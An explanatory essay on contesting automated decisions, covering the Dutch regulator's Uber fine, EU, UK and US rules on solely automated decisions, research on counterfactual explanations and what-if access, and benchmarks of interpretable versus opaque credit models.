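Europe's largest case about automated decisions made without human involvement began in France. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the drivers objected to the information they had received, to transfers of their data outside the EU and to automated decisions that disconnected them from the platform. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority led the investigation, with the CNIL's cooperation. The Dutch authority dealt with the automated decisions last, after fining Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 over the data transfers.

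Those decisions dated from 2018 to 2022. Uber's software tracked people's driving and their passenger ratings. If it detected signs of fraud, it suspended the account. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that the system flagged drivers for apparently taking a detour to inflate the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. Low ratings also led to temporary suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal.

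The AP found that no person had taken part in these decisions, and the CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect on drivers was serious because they could earn nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The AP therefore held that Uber had broken the prohibition in Article 22. It also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decision-making.

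In a decision dated 17 August 2026, the AP fined Uber €824,990,000. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025. The legal maximum is 4%. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR.

Uber called the fine disproportionate. It said in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that its safeguards include human reviews and a chance to appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA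 fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary dated 8 October, confirms that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed, and that no court has given a final ruling.

Uber and the AP thus disagree about whether software alone ever removed a driver permanently. Uber could win that point and still lose much of the case. Its reported defense of the temporary suspensions was mainly that they were short, so a court may have to decide whether a few days without income affect a driver "significantly".

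A driver could fully understand the rule "Your rating is too low" and still lose work because of a few spiteful passengers. Opacity had little to do with the problem, so a better explanation or an interpretable model would not have helped. A person who read the ratings and heard the driver's side might have helped.

The case gives less support to appeals that come afterwards. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions "first". A driver who needs the income for next week's rent gains little from winning an appeal a month later. Where a decision takes away something the person already has, such as an income or a benefit, it has to be reviewed before it takes effect. Similarly, Thornhill asks for protection in Colorado against avoidable harm while a review is pending.

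### Prohibition, permission and appeal

Under Article 22, Ana's lender may let software alone refuse her only if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on her explicit consent. The lender would probably rely on contractual necessity. But other lenders have staff make these decisions, so it would have to argue that the volume of applications, or the speed customers expect, makes full automation necessary.

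The European Commission wants to make that argument unnecessary. In November 2025 it proposed a wider Digital Omnibus, separate from the one on AI that has since become law. PPC Land reports that the proposal would recast Article 22 as a set of conditions under which companies may decide by software alone, even if a human could have made the decision. It adds that the Uber analysis would have been different under such a text. It might have been, but Uber would still have had to fit the suspensions into one of the exceptions.

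None of this is law yet, and the old Article 22 still applies in December 2026. The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that three-way negotiations come next.

Since 5 February 2026, UK law has generally allowed organisations to make solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made this change by replacing Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and anyone judging that involvement must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data. For other decisions, the organisation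 needs a lawful basis for using the data and must provide the safeguards in Article 22C. It must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

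The difference between UK and EU law would hardly affect a refused borrower in Leeds, since Ana has much the same rights in the EU once her lender qualifies for an exception. The UK text states the duty to inform even more explicitly than the safeguards listed in the EU's Article 22. A suspended driver in Leeds would be affected more, because software may now suspend an account without anyone checking first, as long as the driver can get a human review afterwards. The practice that cost Uber €825 million could therefore be lawful in the UK with a working appeal.

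The British safeguards are not fully settled. Article 22D lets a minister decide, through regulations that Parliament must approve, whether certain kinds of case count as having meaningful human involvement. A future government could use that power to accept a fairly light check. The guidance on what the standard requires is also unfinished. The Information Commission, which succeeded the ICO, still listed it as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November.

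Under California rules that apply from January 2027, a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision must normally let people opt out, but it can instead let them appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider the information the person sends in, and have the authority to overturn the decision. An employer does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the technology only to assess whether an applicant can do the job, as long as the technology works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate.

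In Colorado, a person can ask for an AI decision to be reconsidered, under rules that are still in draft. Thornhill's comment distinguishes a request to correct a false record from a request to dispute what the system inferred from a record the person accepts. An organisation might treat these as the same request, but an office that only fixes typing errors would handle only the first.

US federal lending law emphasizes explanation over review, the opposite of the British model. Regulation B entitles a refused borrower to accurate reasons but not to reconsideration. She can dispute a false entry with the credit bureau under a separate statute, then apply again.

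### Appealing without knowing the reasons

Critics of this view object that people can't appeal against reasons they don't know. Ana can't argue that the lender misread her missed payment if she doesn't know that it mattered. Regulators seem to agree. In its loan example, the ICO's draft says that only someone with the details of the decision can challenge it. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the AP sees explanation as serving people's rights to human intervention and to challenge a decision.

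Supporters of this view reply that a reviewer who decides afresh does not need to be told where the first decision went wrong. If she checks each entry in the file against the documents, she will find the false one even if nobody knows how much weight the model gave it. Ana can help by reading her own data. She would recognise an out-of-date address even in a list of 300 facts that didn't show which ones affected the decision.

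The strength of this reply depends on whether the reviewer has a standard to apply. It is strongest for benefit claims, because legislation sets the conditions, and a reviewer can check whether the claimant has the required contributions without knowing the model's reasons. Loans are harder, since nobody has a legal right to one. The reviewer can apply the lender's own policy, but if that policy amounts to "lend to those whom the model scores well", the reviewer has nothing to examine except the score. The lender would first have to write a rule that a person can apply, such as the €400 a month.

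The reply is weak for hiring decisions. Suppose software ranks 400 applicants and the employer interviews the top ten. A reviewer cannot conclude that the applicant ranked 62nd deserved an interview without comparing her with at least some of those ranked higher, and by then the employer may have filled the job. The rejected applicant needs to know what counted against her, because otherwise she can only ask the employer to reassess everyone.

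Recital 71, in the preamble to the GDPR, gives the reply a little legal support. The recital, which the CJEU quoted in *SCHUFA*, mentions human intervention and the chance to express a view, and then an explanation of "the decision reached after such assessment". If "such assessment" means the human review, the lender owes Ana the reviewer's reasons, which it can supply. But the phrase could equally mean the automated assessment, and in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court required an explanation of the procedure that the company had actually applied to the customer's data. So Ana's lender cannot offer her a review instead of an explanation.

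A fresh decision also doesn't change the model. If the model marks down everyone from a certain district, a reviewer may approve each resident who appeals without noticing the pattern, and those who don't appeal stay refused. Many won't appeal because they don't know they can. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, warns that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them, and PPC Land cites a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five people did not know of their right to human intervention. As a partial remedy for faults in the model, the ICO's draft tells organisations to track the results of their reviews, since reviewers who regularly change decisions may have found a fault in the system. This tests the model only if reviewers overturn bad decisions when they see them.

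## Whether approximate explanations help people challenge decisions

A reviewer can correct Ana's refusal only if she asks for a review, and whether she asks will depend partly on the lender's letter. Those who think an explanation need only serve its purpose expect even a rough one to help, because it points her towards possible errors. Critics expect a rough explanation to reassure her without giving her anything she could use. We can settle part of this disagreement by working out what Ana could conclude from an explanation if she believed all of it. The rest depends on how people behave, which researchers have begun to test.

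### Two standards for a correct decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, start from what the lender is trying to do, which is to lend to people who will repay. A decision is normatively correct if it matches that fact, so refusing Ana is normatively correct only if she would have defaulted. Nobody can observe this in advance. The lender therefore accepts some risk and lends whenever the probability of repayment is above a threshold τ. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows this rule with the true facts and the true probability:

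approve if Pr(repays | true facts) > τ

The lender's actual decision uses the recorded facts and the model's estimate:

approve if estimate(recorded facts) > τ

It can go wrong because the estimate is off or because the record is false.

The two standards can conflict. If 80% of people with Ana's facts repay and the lender requires 90%, refusing her is epistemically correct even if she would repay. Both standards are the lender's own, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the lender's aims are fair. They expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court, and a lender will find it hard to defend a decision that breaks its own rule.

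They then rank what an applicant might be able to establish, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What Ana would establish | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | She would in fact repay | Relevant facts that the lender left out |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true facts put her above the threshold | False data in her file, or equally good models that disagree about her |
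| "Somewhere" contestability | The model decides wrongly about some file close to hers | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| "Somewhere" inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some file close to hers | A LIME result that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

### Why a strange explanation is not enough

People usually contest a decision by comparing its explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example from the dataset of German borrowers. Their model rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. The difference is tiny, and asking for more money should not make approval more likely.

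Something is clearly wrong with this model, but the refusal may still be right. If two applications this similar should get the same decision, either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382 is a mistake, and the counterfactual does not show which.

In a simple case adapted from their proofs, a lender approves anyone whose estimated probability of repaying is above 50%, but its model doubles the true probability for people below that level. An applicant whose true probability is 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A similar applicant whose true probability is 26% gets an estimate of 52% and is approved. The first applicant could point to the second and complain of inconsistency, but the lender's mistake was to approve the second.

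LIME gives even weaker grounds for a challenge. For the applicant who asked for 1,344, it also gave loan size a positive weight, which conflicts with the same common-sense rule. If LIME fits the model closely enough, this conflict proves that some of the model's estimates for similar applicants are wrong. But a wrong estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold, so there may be no wrong decision.

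Anchors fail for a similar reason. Suppose the anchor is that the model refuses everyone with a low current-account balance who wants a loan of more than 31 months, but it is common sense that good savings justify a long loan. The model is then wrong about people with low balances and good savings who want long loans, but the applicant who received the anchor may have no savings. If she does have good savings, the refusal already contradicts that common-sense rule, so she doesn't need the anchor to challenge it.

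The German example is extreme. The researchers searched all the refused applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual, and their model was an overgrown decision tree that was right 68% of the time on data where approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. The example doesn't show how often a working lender's model behaves like this. But the logical argument doesn't depend on the example, and it holds even if the explanation is accurate and the rule of thumb is sound, so better explanation methods would not help.

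### Evidence that could reverse the refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence, none of them an explanation in the usual sense, that should persuade a lender to change its decision.

**Equally good models that disagree.** Developers make many choices that the data do not settle, such as the random seed that starts the training. Different choices produce models that predict equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose Ana's lender trained its model 100 times, varying only such choices, and 30 of the resulting models approved her. If she deserves the loan, 70 models are wrong about her. If she doesn't, 30 are. So at least 30% are wrong either way:

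Pr(a randomly drawn model is wrong about Ana) ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse)

This is the weakest of the three. The bound applies to a model drawn at random, but Ana already knows that hers refused her. If the refusal is right, her lender's model is one of the 70 that got it right, and the lender can add that most of the 100 models refused her. A 30–70 split is a good reason for someone to review her file, but it does not show that the refusal was wrong. Even if all 100 models had refused her, the refusal could still be wrong, because they would all have used the other Moreau's missed payment.

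**False data.** Ana can show that she had left the address before the payment was due. If the model approves her file once the lender removes the entry, the lender has to reverse the refusal or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. To make this challenge, she needs to see her data and have "what-if" access, meaning the lender runs the model on altered versions of her file at her request. She doesn't need to know how the model weighs its 300 inputs, so it doesn't matter that nobody can confirm a ranking of their importance.

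**Neglected facts.** The online form did not ask about Ana's recent pay rise. A refusal can be epistemically correct on the facts in the form and still be wrong once the lender considers her new salary. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal predictor makes no more mistakes on average when it has additional facts. But the lender has no model that uses the pay rise, so Ana must argue for how much it should count. The theorem also assumes that the lender learns the extra fact about everyone, whereas refused applicants will volunteer only the facts that help them. A lender that took these facts at face value could approve too many loans.

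They argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three. Its right to express a point of view would cover the pay rise, and they read the right to an explanation broadly enough to include what-if queries and the degree of disagreement among models. The case is strongest for false data, because people have a separate right to see and correct it. The counterfactual the Court suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* resembles the answer to one what-if query, except that the company can choose the query. The judgment does not suggest that a lender must train a hundred models to show how much they disagree.

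### Letting Ana question the model

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a lower standard. It calls a decision contestable if the person has enough evidence to start a review, even if that evidence is not enough to overturn the decision. The applicant who should have asked for 38 more might meet this standard. But most models make mistakes somewhere, as Freiesleben and colleagues point out, so a lender that opened a review for every oddity would review many sound decisions.

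Whether a counterfactual clears even the lower bar depends on what went wrong. Huang and Grote work through three cases.

Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for low-skilled service jobs because of a personality test. If he could learn that a better result would have got him an interview, he could start to build a discrimination claim, but he would still have to show that his condition affected the result and had little bearing on the work.

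Yaojun, an invented patient, learns that a model rated him at high risk of chronic fatigue and would not have done so if he were not vegan. The pattern is sensible in general because vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual helps him challenge the prediction only because he knows that he has thalassemia and how it and a vegan diet affect iron levels.

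Aisha, also a hypothetical person, is refused a mortgage because the bank's record of her debt-to-income ratio is wrong. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio and give a figure she already met. Huang and Grote think the bank should simply ask her to confirm her record, and Ana is in the same position.

Counterfactuals chosen for recourse are especially unlikely to help people contest a decision. A lender giving useful advice will mention things the applicant can change, such as debt, but evidence of discrimination usually concerns things she can't, such as age or sex. Even a counterfactual that changes one of these characteristics may not reveal discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if she were white or a man, but accept her if she were a white man. With five such characteristics, there are 31 combinations of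 changes to test. If the model never receives a person's sex or race, no counterfactual can test them directly, and any discrimination has to work through stand-ins such as a postcode.

Huang and Grote therefore want to let people put a limited number of their own questions to the model. This would make it harder for the lender to send only convenient counterfactuals. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it.

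If Ana could ask only five questions, she could not check all 300 facts. But if she had already read her data, she would know to ask first what would happen without the missed payment. Someone who didn't know where to start might waste all five questions. Huang and Grote compare this person to a patient who cannot tell a doctor which lifestyle change might explain a headache. They suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge could help people choose what to ask. That would cost far more than an automated letter, and they leave open what cost is acceptable.

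So both groups of researchers arrived at what-if access by different routes. Neither has tried it on people who were refused something.

### Explanations and credit decisions

The largest relevant experiment comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) showed 8,860 UK adults five invented credit applications and asked them to imagine being the applicant. Each participant saw the applicant's profile, the decision and one of four types of explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. Participants earned money for correct answers.

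Two of the five decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In the first refusal, the algorithm's data included a debt-collection account that the applicant did not have. In the second, the algorithm used only debt-collection accounts and left out an income of £180,000. In the third, it left out an income of £280,000.

The comparison group saw an overview of all the data available to the algorithm, but not how the algorithm used it. A second group saw which factors the algorithm considered, how important they were and in which direction they counted. A third group also saw the sources of the data and the averages for past applicants. A fourth group saw all of this and the exact decision rule. The table gives the comparison group's result and how far each other group's result differed from it, in percentage points.

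| | Data overview | Factors | Factors and data | Factors, data and exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored income | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging errors | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

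People who learned more about the algorithm's logic were more confident but worse at noticing when the logic was bad. Belton and colleagues suggest they checked whether the algorithm had followed its rule and stopped asking whether the rule made sense. The researchers compared the last two groups to isolate the effect of adding the exact rule, and found that it cut correct challenges by 12 points when the algorithm relied on one factor and by 5 points when the algorithm ignored income.

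This supports the critics, but it also complicates the case for replacing opaque models with interpretable ones. The algorithm was a simple decision tree, so its reasons could be stated as an exact rule, which is what an interpretable model can offer. Doctors who read the pneumonia model could see that the asthma pattern was dangerous, but members of the public who read a credit rule mostly seem to have taken it as given.

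The results were more favorable to explanations when the algorithm used false data, which is the case that matters most to Ana. More than nine in ten people in every group caught the false data. But their task was much easier than Ana's, because they had both a correct profile and the algorithm's data in front of them and only had to notice that the two differed. A letter that lists four principal reasons does not give Ana the data to compare.

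The experiment also had no group that received no explanation, so it cannot show whether explanations are better than none. Participants could challenge a decision with one click, without filling in a form or finding evidence. Belton and colleagues warn that the results may be specific to their scenarios.

### Trust and the intention to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court ruling that a judge had made with the help of AI. Some participants received an explanation of how the AI worked, some received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received neither. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives the results on seven-point scales.

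| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling they were treated with respect, and they see the results as good news for the legitimacy of courts. They may be right, since an explanation that persuades someone not to appeal a sound ruling saves everybody time and money.

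But the study did not distinguish sound decisions from unsound ones, so those less inclined to appeal could include people who should have. The two explanations also had almost the same effect. Explaining the actual result reduced the intention to appeal by 0.93 points, and explaining how the AI works in general reduced it by 0.80, even though a general explanation contains nothing that could help someone find a mistake in their own case. A lender that wanted fewer complaints could therefore get most of the reduction by giving every applicant the same general explanation.

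These were stated intentions about an imagined ruling, and real litigants with money or liberty at stake might behave differently.

### Accurate and inaccurate explanations compared

Neither experiment varied how faithful the explanation was, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so directly. The researchers showed 200 people a series of wiggly curves and said an AI had sorted them into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a particular peak or a dip, which was hard to pick out from the other wiggles. A coloured band, like the output of a feature attribution method, marked that stretch.

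The researchers used no real AI and built the curves themselves, so they knew the true explanation and could shift the band by exact amounts. For a quarter of the participants, the band covered the whole of the right stretch, and for the others it covered 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, everyone predicted the AI's answer for 20 new curves. Guessing would get half of them right.

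| Faithfulness of the explanation | Correct predictions | Participants who could describe the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

An explanation that was 70% right was thus close to useless. This casts doubt on the idea that a rough explanation gives a person a rough understanding. The drop from 100% to 85% was too uncertain to interpret, so slight unfaithfulness may do little harm. But a lender would need to know that its explanations were only slightly unfaithful, and with an opaque model it usually can't.

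Participants' ratings of the explanations matched their actual performance only when the explanations were fully faithful, so people given less faithful explanations could not tell how well they were doing. Fully faithful explanations did not guarantee understanding, since many people who received them did no better than chance.

Reading a coloured band on an unlabelled curve is very different from reading a letter about card debt. Ana knows what debt is and can use that knowledge to question a bad explanation, but the researchers deliberately kept participants from drawing on what they already knew. Earlier experiments that Baer and colleagues review used more familiar material, such as photographs of birds, and compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones. The wrong explanations also made people worse at the task, especially non-experts. In a similar study on architectural styles,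 participants still did worse when they later worked without the AI.

Other work suggests that the form of an explanation matters as well as its accuracy. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust in a language model, meaning the proportion of wrong answers among those that people judged to be right. False trust was very high when explanations only supported the answer, and lowest when they gave points for and against it. A refusal letter that gives only the reasons against the applicant is one-sided in the same way. A lender could add what counted in her favour, though no law in the table of duties explicitly requires this.

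Missing information does not seem to make people more cautious. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), participants who got counterfactuals with a range of values relied on an AI more than those who got no explanation. Counterfactuals with a single figure had no statistically significant effect compared with no explanation. When the researchers hid key facts, the ranges no longer made a difference, and participants in every group still relied on the AI in most scenarios.

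### What a decisive trial would measure

Asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation will not show whether it helps them challenge a decision. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 Americans to choose the best age to claim a state pension. After each practice question, one group received a real explanation, such as that a person with a long life expectancy should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group received an empty explanation, which said only that the recommended age would bring in the most money. A third group received none. In a later test, the first group was off by 2.52 years on average, the second by 3.05 and the third by 2.87. The empty explanations taught people nothing, but those who received them were as satisfied with the AI as those who received real ones.

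To show whether explanations help people challenge mistakes, a study needs to count the appeals against wrong decisions as well as the total number of appeals. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Without an explanation, 300 people challenge the refusal, including 30 of the wrongly refused. With an explanation, only 200 do. If those 200 include 60 of the wrongly refused, the explanation has doubled the number of mistakes that are challenged, but if they include only 15, it has halved that number.

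A useful trial would therefore compare how many wrong and how many right decisions people challenge. It should also record whether each challenge identifies the real mistake and includes evidence that would justify a review, because a complaint about card debt will not correct a missed payment recorded in error. Some participants would get letters with faithful reasons, deliberately unfaithful reasons, empty reasons or no reasons. Others should get a copy of their data and a few what-if queries instead. Researchers could use a scorecard to make the decisions, since they can read its true reasons from the table and then alter some of the letters.

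A lender could run such a trial by randomly sending real applicants different lawful letters. After the deadline for challenges, its staff would check a random sample of the files against original documents, reverse any refusal that rested on false data, and see which of those applicants had already complained. Finding wrong predictions would be harder and more expensive, because the lender would have to lend to a random few of the people its model had refused and wait to see who repaid.

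## How much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models

A rule requiring scorecards would cost Ana's lender very little if a scorecard predicts repayment as well as the model of two thousand decision trees that the lender used to refuse her. If the scorecard predicts worse, the lender will turn away more people who would have repaid and lend to more who won't. Rudin expects interpretable models to lose little accuracy on data like Ana's, while Douglas accepts that opaque models tend to predict better.

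Researchers often measure accuracy with the AUC, or "area under the curve". For a lending model, the AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### The early comparisons

Evidence for Rudin's side predates the current dispute. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand had shown more than 15 years earlier that simple models often reach over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a popular collection of public datasets.

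The best-known credit example comes from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which released data for a competition on explaining opaque models after the fact. The organisers thought no model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents a single decision tree whose accuracy, about 72%, is comparable to that of boosted trees and deep neural networks.

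In criminal justice, Rudin's short list of rules matched COMPAS, and Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported in 2018 that a linear formula using only age and number of previous convictions did about as well. These results count against COMPAS, but an opaque model might still do better with richer data. The COMPAS dataset described in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) has only six inputs for each of 6,172 people, which gives a complex model little information to use.

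*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model, which add together one curve per input, with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. It found "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability.

### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set a harder test in *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51 after removing duplicates, artificial data and datasets with serious quality problems. They tested 16 methods, including a linear model and the explainable boosting machine, an additive model that can also have terms for pairs of inputs. The table gives AUCs for the credit datasets and two health datasets, using the better of each method's default and tuned settings.

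| Prediction | Linear | Additive | Best boosted trees | Best of all methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious late payment (GiveMeSomeCredit) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| Repayment of home-equity credit (FICO's data) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Credit risk, German borrowers | 0.781 | 0.790 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Credit card default, Taiwan | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| Diabetes | 0.832 | 0.840 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
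| Hospital readmission of diabetic patients | 0.648 | 0.662 | 0.671 | 0.671 |

On the two largest credit datasets, the linear model loses a lot of accuracy and the additive model loses almost none. A linear model has to add the same amount of risk for every extra euro of debt, while an additive model can fit a curve that rises steeply and then flattens. A points scorecard can also capture this pattern, since each band of debt can be assigned any number of points. So a study that tests only a linear model will greatly overstate how much accuracy is lost by using interpretable models.

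The additive model sometimes performs worse than other models. On data that sort pregnant women by level of health risk, Erickson and colleagues measured performance with log loss, which penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower. The additive model scored 0.56, the best boosted trees 0.46 and the best method 0.41. The additive model also did much worse at predicting which drivers would accept a shop's coupon, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.844 for boosted trees. A driver's choice probably depends on the combination of hour, destination and passengers. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes this as the general weakness of additive models, which lose accuracy when many inputs matter only in combination.

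Opaque models have improved since then. The strongest are now pre-trained on many tables, so they can make predictions from a lender's past cases with little or no further training. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the TabArena leaderboard as of October 2026, which ranks 99 entries by Elo, the rating system used in chess. On the classification datasets, the pre-trained model LimiX-2 has 1,929 points, the best boosted trees 1,416, the additive model 1,302 and the linear model 1,070. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. LimiX-2 should therefore beat the additive model on about 97% of datasets, and the boosted trees should beat the additive model on about two-thirds.

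Elo counts wins and ignores their size, so those odds don't show how much accuracy the additive model loses. The leaderboard also reports how much lower the best method's error is than the additive model's on each dataset, and the average is 22%. This gap also varies widely between datasets. In predicting whether airline customers were satisfied, the additive model's AUC was 0.986 and the best single method's was 0.995, so the best method's error (1 − AUC) was 64% lower. On GiveMeSomeCredit, it was only 1.5% lower. The new pre-trained models may have widened the gap on credit data since 2025, but an average over 38 datasets can't show by how much.

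A lender also can't look up the best interpretable method in advance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 such methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and short learned formulas usually performed best at predicting a number. For choosing between two classes, such as repay or default, there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not help predict which method would perform best.

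### Why different models often tie

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many roughly equally accurate models the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Can we Agree?* (2023) defines the Rashomon set as

R = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Rudin argues that if many of the models under consideration have an error within a tolerable margin of the best model's, at least one of them is probably a model that people can read.

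Possible models can be pictured as points on a map, with models that behave alike close together. If the accurate models fill a wide region and every complicated model has a simpler one nearby, then some of the simpler models must also be accurate. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this. The result depends heavily on the assumption that a simpler model is always nearby, which fails when the true pattern is intricate and small departures from it significantly reduce accuracy.

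Rudin's later essay, *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), traces the effect to noise in the world. Whether Ana repays depends partly on whether she falls ill or loses her job next year. No model can predict those events from her file, so all competent models reach roughly the same accuracy, and a complicated one gains little from its extra detail. Predicting the loudness of an aircraft wing in a wind tunnel is a very different problem, because physical measurements determine it almost completely. In Erickson and colleagues' tests on that problem, the additive model's typical error was 1.96 decibels, compared with 1.33 for boosted trees and 1.11 for a pre-trained model.

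*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running many different types of algorithm to see whether they perform alike. On the GiveMeSomeCredit loan data, nine methods as different as boosted trees and neural networks scored between 0.864 and 0.867. On the pregnancy data, the same nine ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 in log loss. An interpretable model is therefore much more likely to match the accuracy of the others on the loan data than on the pregnancy data.

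The check has limits. Rudin concedes that interpretable models may be hard to find even where they exist. In the theorem, "simpler" means a smaller class of formulas, and a loan officer might still be unable to read those formulas. Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals, so switching to an additive model with the same AUC would still change who gets a loan.

### What the gap means for 10,000 applicants

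*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a study for the US research centre FinRegLab, can be used to convert an AUC difference of 0.02 into a number of people. It compares logistic regression, the traditional basis for scorecards, with XGBoost, a common form of boosted trees, using records from a national credit bureau on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The XGBoost model had 1,414 trees, so it is a fair stand-in for the one used to refuse Ana. The XGBoost model's AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.865 for logistic regression.

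They then simulated lenders that approve everyone whose predicted risk of default is below 3%, 5% or 7%. A 3% cut-off is typical of mainstream lenders, and 7% is typical of lenders that charge more and accept more risk.

Converting the percentages into numbers of people requires the share of applicants who would default. Under logistic regression, applicants between the 3% and 5% cut-offs made up 9.7% of all applicants and 9.6% of all defaulters, so they defaulted at about the average rate. If the model's probabilities are right, that average lies between 3% and 5%. The table is based on a rate of 4%, or 400 defaulters among 10,000 applicants, and on the assumptions that the other 9,600 would repay and that the lender always follows the cut-off.

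| Cut-off | Would repay but refused: logistic regression | Would repay but refused: XGBoost | Would default but approved: logistic regression | Would default but approved: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3,132 | 2,879 | 50 | 45 |
| 5% | 2,200 | 2,076 | 88 | 76 |
| 7% | 1,626 | 1,591 | 127 | 109 |

A mainstream lender that replaced XGBoost with logistic regression would refuse 253 more people who would have repaid and approve 5 more who would default. The lender with the 7% cut-off would have 18 more defaults and 35 more mistaken refusals, with most of the cost coming from the defaults. The number of extra refusals at the 3% cut-off hardly depends on the assumed default rate, and would still be about 250 with 225 defaulters.

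Mistakenly refusing 250 more people is a serious harm, but the opaque model already refuses nearly 2,900 applicants who would have repaid, so most mistaken refusals would happen with either model.

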